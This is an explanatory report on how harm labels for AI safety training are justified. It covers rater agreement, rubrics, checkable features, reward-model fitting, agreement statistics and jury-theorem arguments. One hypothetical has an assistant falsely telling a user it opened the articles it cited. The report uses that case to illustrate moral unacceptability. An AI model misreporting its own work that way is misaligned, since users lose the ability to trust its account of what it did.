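# What justifies a label of harmful or morally acceptable in AI training: rater agreement, written rubrics and checkable features

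## What a harm label says and how training uses it

Developers train AI assistants in two broad stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, so it can reproduce whatever that writing contained, including abuse and dangerous advice. Developers then train the model further on judgements of its answers, and many of those judgements are labels. A label is a recorded judgement of a response, or of which of two responses is better, that is used as training data. In safety work, the judgement is usually that a response is unsafe or that one response is more harmful than another, and sometimes that a response is morally unacceptable.

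Labels shape what an assistant tells a great many people, so it matters what justifies them. Developers and researchers offer three kinds of justification: raters (the people who give labels) agree on the label, the label follows from a rubric (a written standard for judging responses), or the response has features that anyone can check without first deciding whether it is harmful. Each kind fails in some cases, often ones that look simple.

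### From a comparison to a behaviour

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which raters ranked possible responses to users who spoke of self-harm. Some raters favoured responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to thin instructions, which leave raters to fall back on their own assumptions, and add that fixing them often means paying for new labels.

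Suppose a user says they live in Lisbon and want to hurt themselves. Response A is sympathetic and gives the US crisis line number. Response B is equally sympathetic, urges the user to call the local emergency services and offers to help find a Portuguese crisis line. A rater prefers A, and that choice becomes the label.

Developers usually use such choices to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on what role raters' judgements ought to play, describes the steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any response. They then adjust the assistant to produce responses that score higher.

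The reward model is typically a language model with a single number as its output. To fit it, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, write it in essentially this form, where x is the prompt and R is the score:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(x, A)) / [exp(R(x, A)) + exp(R(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), with Δ = R(x, A) − R(x, B)

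Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap Δ is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Each recorded choice carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the total penalty over thousands of records. If three raters in four pick A, the penalty for that pair is lowest when the gap is ln 3, about 1.1.

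The gap between two responses' scores reflects how often raters would choose one over the other, not how bad either one is. A trivial difference that every rater notices therefore produces a wider gap than a grave one that splits them. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding ten to both changes nothing, so comparisons alone can't establish whether either response was acceptable.

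Some information is lost even earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and influential account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful of two replies at each turn. The developers then treated the less harmful reply as the preferred one. The formula's predictions from the resulting scores matched raters' actual choices well for helpfulness data, but were slightly under-confident for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

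In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater needs to look at these answers. If the reward model was trained on enough labels like the one for response A, an answer with the US number will tend to score well, and the assistant will tend to give that number to users in Lisbon as well as Chicago. Bai and colleagues also found that the scores become unreliable when training pushes them far above the range the researchers had tested. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the labeled pairs, so the labels matter just as much.

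### What a record holds

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset Ji and colleagues built at Peking University, shows how much a label can leave unspecified. It holds 166,800 comparisons and about 265,000 single question-and-answer pairs. Each response is labeled safe or unsafe, and unsafe responses also have one or more of 19 harm categories and one of three severity grades. In the part that separates helpfulness from harmlessness, each comparison has a preference for each. Two records that the team printed follow, with the texts shortened to descriptions.

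| Field | Bribery record | Hacking record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How to bribe an official and leave no evidence | How to break into a government database and steal secrets |
| Response A | Explains how to hide the payment | Describes methods of attack |
| Label on A | Unsafe: privacy violation, economic crime, white-collar crime; moderate | Unsafe: national security, cybercrime; severe |
| Response B | Warns that bribery is illegal, suggests a lawyer | Describes much the same methods, more briefly |
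| Label on B | Safe | Unsafe: national security, cybercrime; severe |
| More helpful | B | A |
| More harmless | B | B |

In the hacking record, both responses help with a serious crime and have identical harm categories and severity, but B is still labelled "more harmless". The guidelines tell raters to pick a safer response even when both have the same grade, unless the texts are nearly alike. Training on that preference alone pushes the assistant towards B. Ji and colleagues avoid this by fitting a second model, called a cost model. Extra terms in its penalty drive the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Zero then marks the boundary between harmful and harmless, which the comparison formula alone cannot supply.

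Developers do not always take this precaution. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses in two widely used datasets. It classified 82.2% of the "chosen" responses in the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs they used as unsafe. In the dataset that Bai and colleagues released, it classified 87.2% of the "rejected" responses as safe, because many had been rejected for being less helpful. Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", which is an overstatement. A label that marks B as the less harmful of two harmful responses may be correct, and the error is to read it as "B is safe". The 82.2% figure also depends on how one model interpreted one policy. Ji and colleagues' own labels mark 54% of all their question-and-answer pairs as safe, though they cover a larger and different selection.

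A prompt's harm label can also be mistaken for a label on the whole exchange. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 exchanges between a user and a model. They agreed with each other on about 93% of the exchanges, but with the prompts' existing labels on only 61% and 57%. Most of the gap came from safe responses to malicious prompts. A developer who copies the prompt's label onto such an exchange marks a safe exchange as harmful.

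People no longer give all of these labels, and in some datasets they give none. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build such data, describes a shift towards graders, which are language models that give labels or check features in place of a person. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 wrote a first label with its reasons, a team of 28 raters revised it, and GPT-4 then inspected its quality before human inspectors did. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on models more heavily. Each of its 53,101 records joins a text query and an image to a safety label, a chosen response and a rejected one. Three graders vote on whether the query and image together are unsafe. One of these graders also compares pairs of candidate responses for harmlessness and for helpfulness, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. Two reward models fitted to those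 comparisons then score nine candidates, and the candidate with the best weighted mix of the two scores becomes the "chosen" response. The "rejected" response is a random pick from the other eight, so it may be just as harmless as the chosen one.

Graders, like raters, work from instructions, and these can be brief about what counts as harmless. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) prints an instruction to choose the more harmless of two responses and to consider helpfulness only if they are equally harmless. The grader's choice therefore depends first on what "harmless" covers.

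Some datasets record the basis for a label along with the label itself. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about AI agents that handle personal information, raters state which of two responses they prefer and write out their reasons. They also mark whether each response leaks something sensitive or omits something the task needed, and describe the leak or omission. A later reader who doubts a preference can look up these details.

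### Harmful and unacceptable

Calling response A more harmful than response B is partly a prediction that A is more likely to leave somebody worse off. An investigator could in principle test that prediction by following what happened to the people concerned. The label also involves a value judgement, since somebody has to decide which effects count as harm. Ji and colleagues' guidelines list physical, psychological, social, economic, political and emotional harm, and leave the list open.

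"Morally acceptable" is a claim about what people may do. An action's effects often decide whether it is acceptable, but honesty, consent and what people are entitled to also matter, so even a complete record of the effects would not settle the question on its own.

An answer can be harmful but morally acceptable, or harmless but unacceptable. For example, a patient pastes in a pathology report and asks how long people with this diagnosis usually live. An accurate and kindly worded answer may well cause weeks of distress, which is psychological and emotional harm by the list above. The answer is still acceptable because the patient asked and has a claim to know. This patient may be better off on balance for knowing, in which case the answer was arguably not harmful. But if someone argues this for every acceptable answer, whatever its effects, they are using "harmful" to give a final moral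 verdict and no longer to describe effects.

A user asks whether the assistant opened the three articles it cited, and the assistant falsely says that it did. The citations are correct, and the user relies on them and is no worse off. Most people would still hold that the assistant should not say this. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will answer that a habit of lying does damage in the long run, but the label applies to one response rather than to the habit.

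Working guidelines mix judgments of harm with judgments of propriety. Ji and colleagues define "unsafe" by harm, but their examples of unsafe responses include a list of swear words that the user had asked for. It is hard to say whom the list harms, and labeling it unsafe applies a standard of propriety under the name of safety. Mu and colleagues are more open about making a similar judgment. Their rules rank a refusal that scolds the user below a plain refusal, although both withhold the same dangerous content, and they list scolding as an undesired quality in its own right.

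The hotline label is wrong mainly about effects. A gives a person at risk a phone number that does not help, and B would have served them better. A rater could miss this even while following a careful rubric. Ji and colleagues' guidelines count a dead link as a sign of an *incorrect* response, and they treat safety as a separate dimension from correctness. By analogy, a useless phone number would lower A's rating for accuracy but not for safety, even though the inaccuracy endangers this user.

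### Three grounds for a label

A ground is whatever someone offers to justify a label. One ground is agreement, meaning that raters who judge independently converge on the label. Another is a rubric, a written standard that yields the label when correctly applied. The standard may be anything from one broad principle to a scored list of criteria. A third is checkable features, which are properties of the response that a person can establish without first deciding whether it is harmful or acceptable. Examples are whether the response contains a phone number and whether that number works from Portugal. In practice these grounds are combined, since raters may agree about how a rubric applies, and a rubric may consist largely of checkable features.

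What justifies a label depends partly on what the developer asked the raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking, with hate speech as the example. In opinion labelling, raters answer "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In rule-applying labelling, they answer "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and are supposed to apply the written criteria even if they disagree with them. When raters give their own opinions, their disagreement may be what the developer wanted to learn, although careless errors look the same in the data. Disagreement between raters applying one standard is a fault, either in how they applied it or in the standard itself. When Röttger and colleagues tried both approaches, raters agreed much more with detailed guidelines.

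Developers who never choose between surveying opinion and applying a consistent rule end up doing neither. Bai and colleagues come close to this. They mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what "harmful" means, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for light checking. But when the team first selected its regular raters, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. That is a very small sample for a survey of what people find harmful, and the raters had no detailed standard of harm to apply instead.

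"Descriptive" has two meanings in the published research. Röttger and colleagues call opinion labelling "descriptive" and rule-applying labelling "prescriptive". In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) use "descriptive" for a label that records whether a factual feature is present, such as whether a dog in a photograph is large, and "normative" for a direct judgement that the dog breaks a building's pet rules. Their "normative" raters have the rule in front of them, so the task would count as prescriptive under Röttger and colleagues' definition. To avoid confusion, this report uses "feature label" for a record that a response has a stated property, and "verdict label" for a direct judgement that the response breaks a norm.

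Whatever justifies a label, it can be judged on its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result, and validity is how far the label measures what its users take it to measure. A grader that always chose the left-hand response in a pair would be reliable, but its labels would not measure which response was better. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) describe a method in which a language model records ten attributes of a prompt and response, and fixed rules turn those attributes into a preference. Anyone can recompute all 465 of their training labels exactly from the stored attributes, but Lyu and Rahmani state that this does not show whether the model recorded the attributes correctly. They also cite work from 2026 on two graders in commercial use, which repeated their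 own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but were severely biased by a response's position in the pair.

Validity can fail even among experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two answers to a medical case and also rated each answer on separate safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, 39% to 46% of their preferences were for an answer they had rated no safer than the one they rejected. For about a fifth of the preferences, the chosen answer was rated no safer on any criterion. "No safer" includes ties, so the chosen answer was not necessarily the more dangerous one. Even so, the results show that a preference is a poor substitute for a safety judgement, even when the same person makes both. Bai and colleagues noticed something similar among ordinary raters, who often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, although they could have found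 this out by clicking on them.

The US hotline number is a mistake of that kind, and it affects the three grounds differently. If most raters chose response A, agreement supports the label, and the count doesn't show that the number is useless in Lisbon. Whether a rubric supports the label depends on its wording. One as broad as "choose the response that is less harmful", which Mu and colleagues quote from earlier work, leaves raters the same discretion that allowed the mistake. A rubric that requires help the user can actually reach reverses the label. Checkable features support or overturn the label, depending on which features somebody thought to record. The feature that Lyu and Rahmani use for crisis resources and professional help has no condition about the user's country, so response A would pass.

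## What agreement between raters can and cannot establish

Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer the response with the US hotline number. Their votes don't make the number work in Lisbon, but they could still matter in three ways. They could be evidence, since so many people are unlikely to be wrong about which response is less harmful. They could settle the question, if a response is unacceptable simply because suitable people reject it. Or they could entitle the developer to act on the result, whether or not the raters are right, because the raters had a right to decide. Each view depends on different facts about the raters, but all three start from a count of votes, and agreement figures are easy to misread.

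### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the raters are inattentive. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures by Artstein and Poesio, discusses a case in which 95% of items belong to one of two categories. Two raters who labeled items at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than guessing.

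Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. It equals the share of items that one rater calls safe times the share that the other calls safe, plus the same product for "harmful".

Harm is rare in much safety data, and kappa can then be low even when percentage agreement is high. The table compares two imaginary sets of 100 responses. Two raters agree on 92 responses in each set, but harmful responses are rare in one set and as common as safe responses in the other.

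| | Harm rare | Harm and safety balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both say harmful | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first says harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on responses that either called harmful | 2 of 10 | 46 of 54 |

In the rare-harm set, each rater calls 94 responses safe and 6 harmful, so expected agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. In the balanced set, each rater splits the responses 50–50, so expected agreement is only 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

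The last row of the table suggests that the low kappa reflects real disagreement. Of the ten responses that either rater called harmful, they agreed on two. The 92% raw agreement consists almost entirely of agreement about the easy cases, so the labels are poor for a developer who wants to find harmful responses. Some researchers nevertheless regard the low kappa as an artefact. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which treats graders as raters, notes that kappa may be deflated when one label dominates and sensibly reports raw agreement alongside it.

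Another remedy is a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa, which assumes that raters who guessed would use every category equally often. With two categories, it equals twice the percentage agreement minus one. It is 0.84 for both columns of the table, so it adds no information to the percentage agreement.

Two people judged 1,050 exchanges for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* and agreed on 93% of them, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.66 and a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.85. One marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both marked the same 93 exchanges, so they agreed on only 54% of the 171 that at least one of them thought harmful. The figures also imply that the same person marked the exchange as harmful in 68 of their 78 disagreements, which looks more like a difference in thresholds than carelessness.

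Labels can also be skewed toward harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models as counsellors, compares a grader with two human annotators. The grader agreed with the first on 86.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.33, and with the second on only 80.0%, but with a higher kappa of 0.39. The published error rates imply that the first annotator called 82 of 91 responses harmful. The grader agreed with this annotator on four of the other nine.

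With more than two raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which is based on the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. If three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees. The observed agreement is the average of these shares across items, and the expected agreement is calculated from the pooled labels of all raters.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

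alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example in which two raters agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095. In a larger example, four raters sort items into five categories, and alpha is 0.743 if the categories have no order. It rises to 0.815 if they are ranked, because near misses then count as smaller disagreements. The rare-harm set above has an alpha of 0.29, the same as its kappa.

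None of these measures has a natural pass mark. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". The terms come from a 1977 scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who gave no evidence for the boundaries.

### How far raters agree

The best-known early figures concern overall preference rather than harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports them for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. The raters who supplied its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Guessing between two responses would give about 50% agreement, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55, if ties were rare. The first group agreed less often even though only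 its members had passed a screening test meant to find people good at spotting harmful outputs.

OpenAI's raters at first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

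Labels for harmlessness have a poor reputation, partly because of a study of the data that Bai and colleagues released. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored the pairs again with eight reward models that ranked highly on a public benchmark. All eight matched the human label on 42.4% of the helpfulness pairs but only 22.3% of the harmlessness pairs. Three or fewer matched it on 21% of the helpfulness pairs and 39% of the harmlessness pairs.

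Much of the apparent unreliability of harm judgments, compared with helpfulness judgments, may come from forcing a choice between two bad responses. In another part of the same study, Yeh and colleagues had three new raters relabel 160 of the pairs and allowed them to answer "both are good" or "both are bad". These raters agreed with one another more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, apparently because they so often agreed that both responses were bad, a verdict the reward models could not output.

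Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, directly tested whether the format of the question affects agreement. They took 720 items from the same dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and had 33 people judge them in two formats. Raters either scored each response alone from 1 to 5, or chose between two responses and said how much better the chosen one was. Agreement was similar in both formats, although developers tend to assume that comparisons are more reliable. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons.

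The more troubling result is that raters agreed with themselves across the two formats hardly more often than they agreed with each other within one format. Each person judged the same items in both formats at different times. In 60% of cases, they either chose the response they had scored higher or were neutral both times. Two different people judging in the same format matched in 54% to 59% of cases. The items with the sharpest disagreement also differed between formats, overlapping by only about a quarter.

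More recent studies of harm ratings report agreement that varies with the model being tested. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses for harmfulness on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.80 overall, 0.82 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for later models and attributes it to real ambiguity in what some models write. Ambiguity may be the cause, but a model whose responses nearly all get the same rating would also have a low alpha, for the same reason that the rare-harm set has a low kappa. *Alignment Drift* itself reports ratings with a low alpha but a high score on Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed for skewed data.

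### Agreement as evidence

The most familiar defence of majority labels treats raters as witnesses. Its premises are these:

1. There is a fact about which response is more harmful, and every rater is answering that question.
2. Each rater is more likely than not to answer correctly.
3. The raters' errors are independent of one another.

If all three conditions hold, the majority is more likely to be right than a single rater, and adding raters makes it more reliable. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* presents it for majority votes between two options.

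Take five raters who are each right with probability 0.7. There are ten ways for exactly three of them to be right, five ways for exactly four and one way for all five, so the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

With eleven such raters, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right 40% of the time, for example, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%.

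Agreement between raters does not reveal which of these situations a developer is in. Suppose that harmful and safe items are equally common, that two raters are each right with probability p on both kinds of item, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and kappa is (2p − 1)². Replacing p with 1 − p changes neither expression, so raters who are right 60% of the time agree with each other on 52% of items, and so do raters who are right 40% of the time. A kappa of 0.55 could come from raters who are right 87% of the time or 13% of the time. The first is usually far more plausible, though whole pools of raters do fall below chance on some kinds of case. The reason for preferring it has to come from outside the agreement count, for example from items whose answers the developer already knows.

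Independence between raters is just as fragile. Artstein and Poesio caution that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong", and the hotline pair is an example. A pool of Americans who all recognise the number and don't think to ask whether it works abroad will choose response A almost unanimously. Adding a thousand more such raters would only make the wrong label look more certain.

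Suppose one case in five contains a trap that misleads every rater, and each rater is right 87.5% of the time on the remaining cases. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, as before. But a majority of five is now right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's requirements of independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The example helps show why, because the raters' errors are independent only within each kind of case, and no rater is competent on the trap cases.

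A defender of agreement can reply by recommending a more varied pool of raters, which helps only if the developer treats an isolated dissent as a reason to look into the case. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that if raters supply evidence about harm, the pool needs people in many different situations, even if it does not match the makeup of the population, because people are often best placed to see how something would harm them. One rater from Lisbon might notice a harm that a hundred from Ohio miss, but a majority vote would discard that rater's answer.

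The first premise is that an objectively correct alternative exists. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a book chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, describe this as the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. It is reasonable for the part of a harm label that predicts who will end up worse off. It is more contentious for moral acceptability, although anyone who thinks moral questions have right answers can accept it there too.

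Even where a right answer exists, raters may not all be looking for it. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". *Three Models* points out that a rater could reasonably apply company policy, a personal view of harm or the standards of the community. If raters apply different standards, they are answering different questions, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives no reason to trust their majority.

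### Whether graders count as further raters

A developer can cheaply add several graders to the vote, as ContraSafe-VL does. The extra votes add evidence only if the graders make different mistakes, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Developers train language models on overlapping web text, and often on labels that other models produced. Yeh and colleagues describe their eight reward models as independently trained, and argue that a committee therefore reduces individual biases. They also say that such models typically learn from preference datasets like UltraFeedback, whose labels GPT-4 supplied. If several of the eight learned GPT-4's biases, their votes will partly repeat the same mistakes.

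When a developer averages raters' scores, correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding raters. If the errors of n raters have the same spread and every pair has correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.5, eight raters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than two.

The evidence on how alike graders are is mixed. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than people did, and suggest that this may reflect a shared bias. It could also mean that the models were more often right, since accurate raters also agree. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that consult documents before they answer, found only modest agreement among three widely used safety classifiers, with a kappa of 0.66 for one pair and 0.47 and 0.48 for the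 others. The classifiers differed systematically by subject. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others, and more about chemical and radiological weapons. The result of a vote among the three on a question about fraud therefore depends partly on who built them.

A grader can also track the average human rating closely and still differ from people in consistent ways. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those of 112 people who had each rated the same 350 conversations. GPT-4's ratings tracked the human average better than those of about four in five individual raters. But GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of them a chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It also rated 21 conversations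 unsafe that most people rated safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased statement that people did not find harmful or had failed to condemn one by the user. Running GPT-4 eight times and taking the majority rating would reproduce both tendencies.

Something similar may explain why the grader in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness* agreed with one of the two human judges on 95.4% of exchanges, more often than the two humans agreed with each other. The grader marked 163 exchanges as harmful, and that judge marked 161. If the grader were used as a third voter, it would mostly agree with that judge, who had the lower threshold for harm. This agreement would not show that the lower threshold is right.

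A developer cannot tell from agreement alone whether two graders are independent, and has to compare their errors on cases with known answers. If each grader is right on 80% of these cases and they err independently, both should be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, they share most of their errors, and the second grader adds very little.

### Agreement as what makes the verdict true

A different defence denies that raters report a fact that exists apart from them. Some properties seem to depend on people's responses. A joke is funny if it amuses people, or at least people with a sense of humour who are in the mood for it. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. They usually say that something has such a property if and only if it would draw a certain response from certain people in certain conditions. Colour is the textbook example. On this view, a tomato is red because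 it would look red to people with normal sight in daylight.

Applied to labels, the argument runs:

1. A response is unacceptable if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would disapprove of it.
2. The raters are suitable judges, and they worked in suitable conditions.
3. The raters disapprove of this response.

The response is therefore unacceptable, and there was nothing further for the raters to get wrong.

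David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic source for a view like this, though it is about art. Hume proposed that the standard of beauty is the joint verdict of true critics, who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good but tastes slightly of leather, and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them, but when the cask is emptied, an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom.

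The story doesn't fit the first premise well, because the key was in the cask before anyone tasted the wine, and the two men detected something the crowd missed. Readers of Hume still disagree about whether the critics' verdict makes a work beautiful or is only the best available sign of its beauty. If it is only a sign, the argument about evidence applies again, with all its conditions.

Even on the stronger reading, Hume does not say that any group's agreement is enough. The agreement must come from suitable judges in suitable conditions, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's results make it hard to say which conditions are suitable. If someone's preference between two chatbot replies can depend on whether they see them side by side, we need a way to decide which arrangement to rely on. Daylight is the accepted condition for judging colour, but nobody has an equivalent for judging a chatbot's reply.

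Raters can also all agree and still be wrong. Suppose a user asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowledge, and the assistant explains how. The raters all come from a community where husbands expect to supervise their wives' correspondence, and they unanimously approve. If these raters are suitable judges, their agreement makes the answer acceptable. But most people will say the raters are mistaken, because a husband who secretly reads his wife's messages wrongs her, whatever her neighbours think.

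The usual reply is that suitable judges must know all the relevant facts, understand what the spying would be like for the wife and have no stake in the outcome. This answers the counterexample, but no developer employs such people. Its raters' votes can at most indicate how ideal judges would vote, so the developer is again relying on agreement as evidence. If the reply goes further and defines a suitable judge as one who judges correctly, the first premise becomes trivially true.

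The argument does succeed for labels that describe people's responses, such as whether a joke would offend people in a particular community. *Three Models* treats these labels as evidence about the community's own beliefs or preferences. The developer therefore needs a representative sample of the community, or people who are unusually good at predicting its reactions. The developer should record the share who object, because a majority vote turns "60% were offended" into "offensive" and discards most of the finding. As in other opinion labelling, a low kappa need not be a defect.

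Even a perfect survey of what offends people does not establish what the assistant may say. For example, an accurate account of a massacre may offend most people in the country whose army carried it out.

### Agreement as a mandate

A city council that votes nine to eight for a cycle lane has not discovered that the lane is a good idea. It has decided the matter, and officials have a reason to build the lane even if they think the vote was foolish. Labels might work in the same way:

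1. People who will live with an assistant's behaviour disagree about what it should say, and somebody has to decide.
2. If those people, or a representative sample of them, decide by a fair procedure, the developer has a reason to comply even when it disagrees.
3. The labels came from a procedure of that kind.

If raters have the authority to decide what counts as harmful, the developer is entitled to train on their decision. *Three Models* calls this the authority model and compares the raters to a "mini-legislature". On this view, raters' judgments count because of who the raters are, not because of what they know. How closely they agree therefore doesn't affect whether the label is justified. A vote of 51 to 49 carries the same mandate as a unanimous one, so there is no more reason to report a kappa for the raters than for an election.

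By the same reasoning, raters who had no standing to decide don't gain it by agreeing unanimously. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. According to *Three Models*, it chose them partly for their agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. However closely such a group agrees, it represents only the company. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with any broader idea of human values.

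That is an objection to how developers choose raters, and a developer could answer it by choosing them at random from the population and asking them a question suited to voters. *Three Models* suggests asking, for example, whether the system "should not be able to produce this output". Someone answering that question knows they are making a decision, which is less clear to someone asked whether a text is harmful.

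A sceptic will say that the developer still chooses the question and the counting method, and can ignore the outcome. *Three Models* replies that governments also create independent agencies and then do not interfere with them. The comparison holds only if the developer does not interfere either. If a company says the public decided but quietly filters or overrules the raters, it shifts the blame for its choices while keeping control of them.

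The case is harder when nothing is wrong with the procedure. Suppose a random sample of citizens votes four to one that an assistant should help anyone find the home address of a man acquitted of a notorious crime. It is hard to believe that this vote entitles the developer to expose him. Defenders of the vote can say that a mandate has limits, as a legislature's does under a constitution, and *Three Models* accepts that the raters' discretion can be limited. But something other than the vote has to set those limits. Voters can also decide that an assistant should always offer a crisis line, but voting can't settle factual questions such as which numbers connect from Portugal.

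Majority rule is fair to outvoted people partly because they can expect to win on other issues, and labelling can easily break this further condition. A religious minority that is outvoted on each of 5,000 pairs about blasphemy has no such prospect, and training a reward model on those pairs will extend the majority's judgement to every later conversation on the subject.

Evidence and mandate can support each other. *Three Models* cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. A pool of raters could have both merits if it had the competence and independence that Condorcet's theorem requires and the standing that a mandate requires. A high kappa doesn't show that the pool has any of these.

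### What low agreement shows

High agreement between raters proves less than it seems to, and a 2026 study of borderline cases suggests that low agreement does not prove that labels are bad.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) wanted a classifier that recognises harmful prompts. They began with WildGuardMix, a public dataset of labelled prompts, and trained three models to estimate how likely each prompt was to be harmful. They kept prompts with an average estimate between 35% and 65%. Many of these disguised a harmful request, for instance as fiction. Six university students then read the prompts without seeing the original labels, wrote a sentence on what the user was trying to achieve and rated each prompt from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The resulting dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 prompts.

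More than one student labelled 225 of those prompts. With the four grades reduced to "safe" and "harmful", the students' kappa on these prompts was 0.55. The students also relabelled 15.2% of all the prompts from WildGuardMix's "safe" to "harmful", and 12.3% from "harmful" to "safe".

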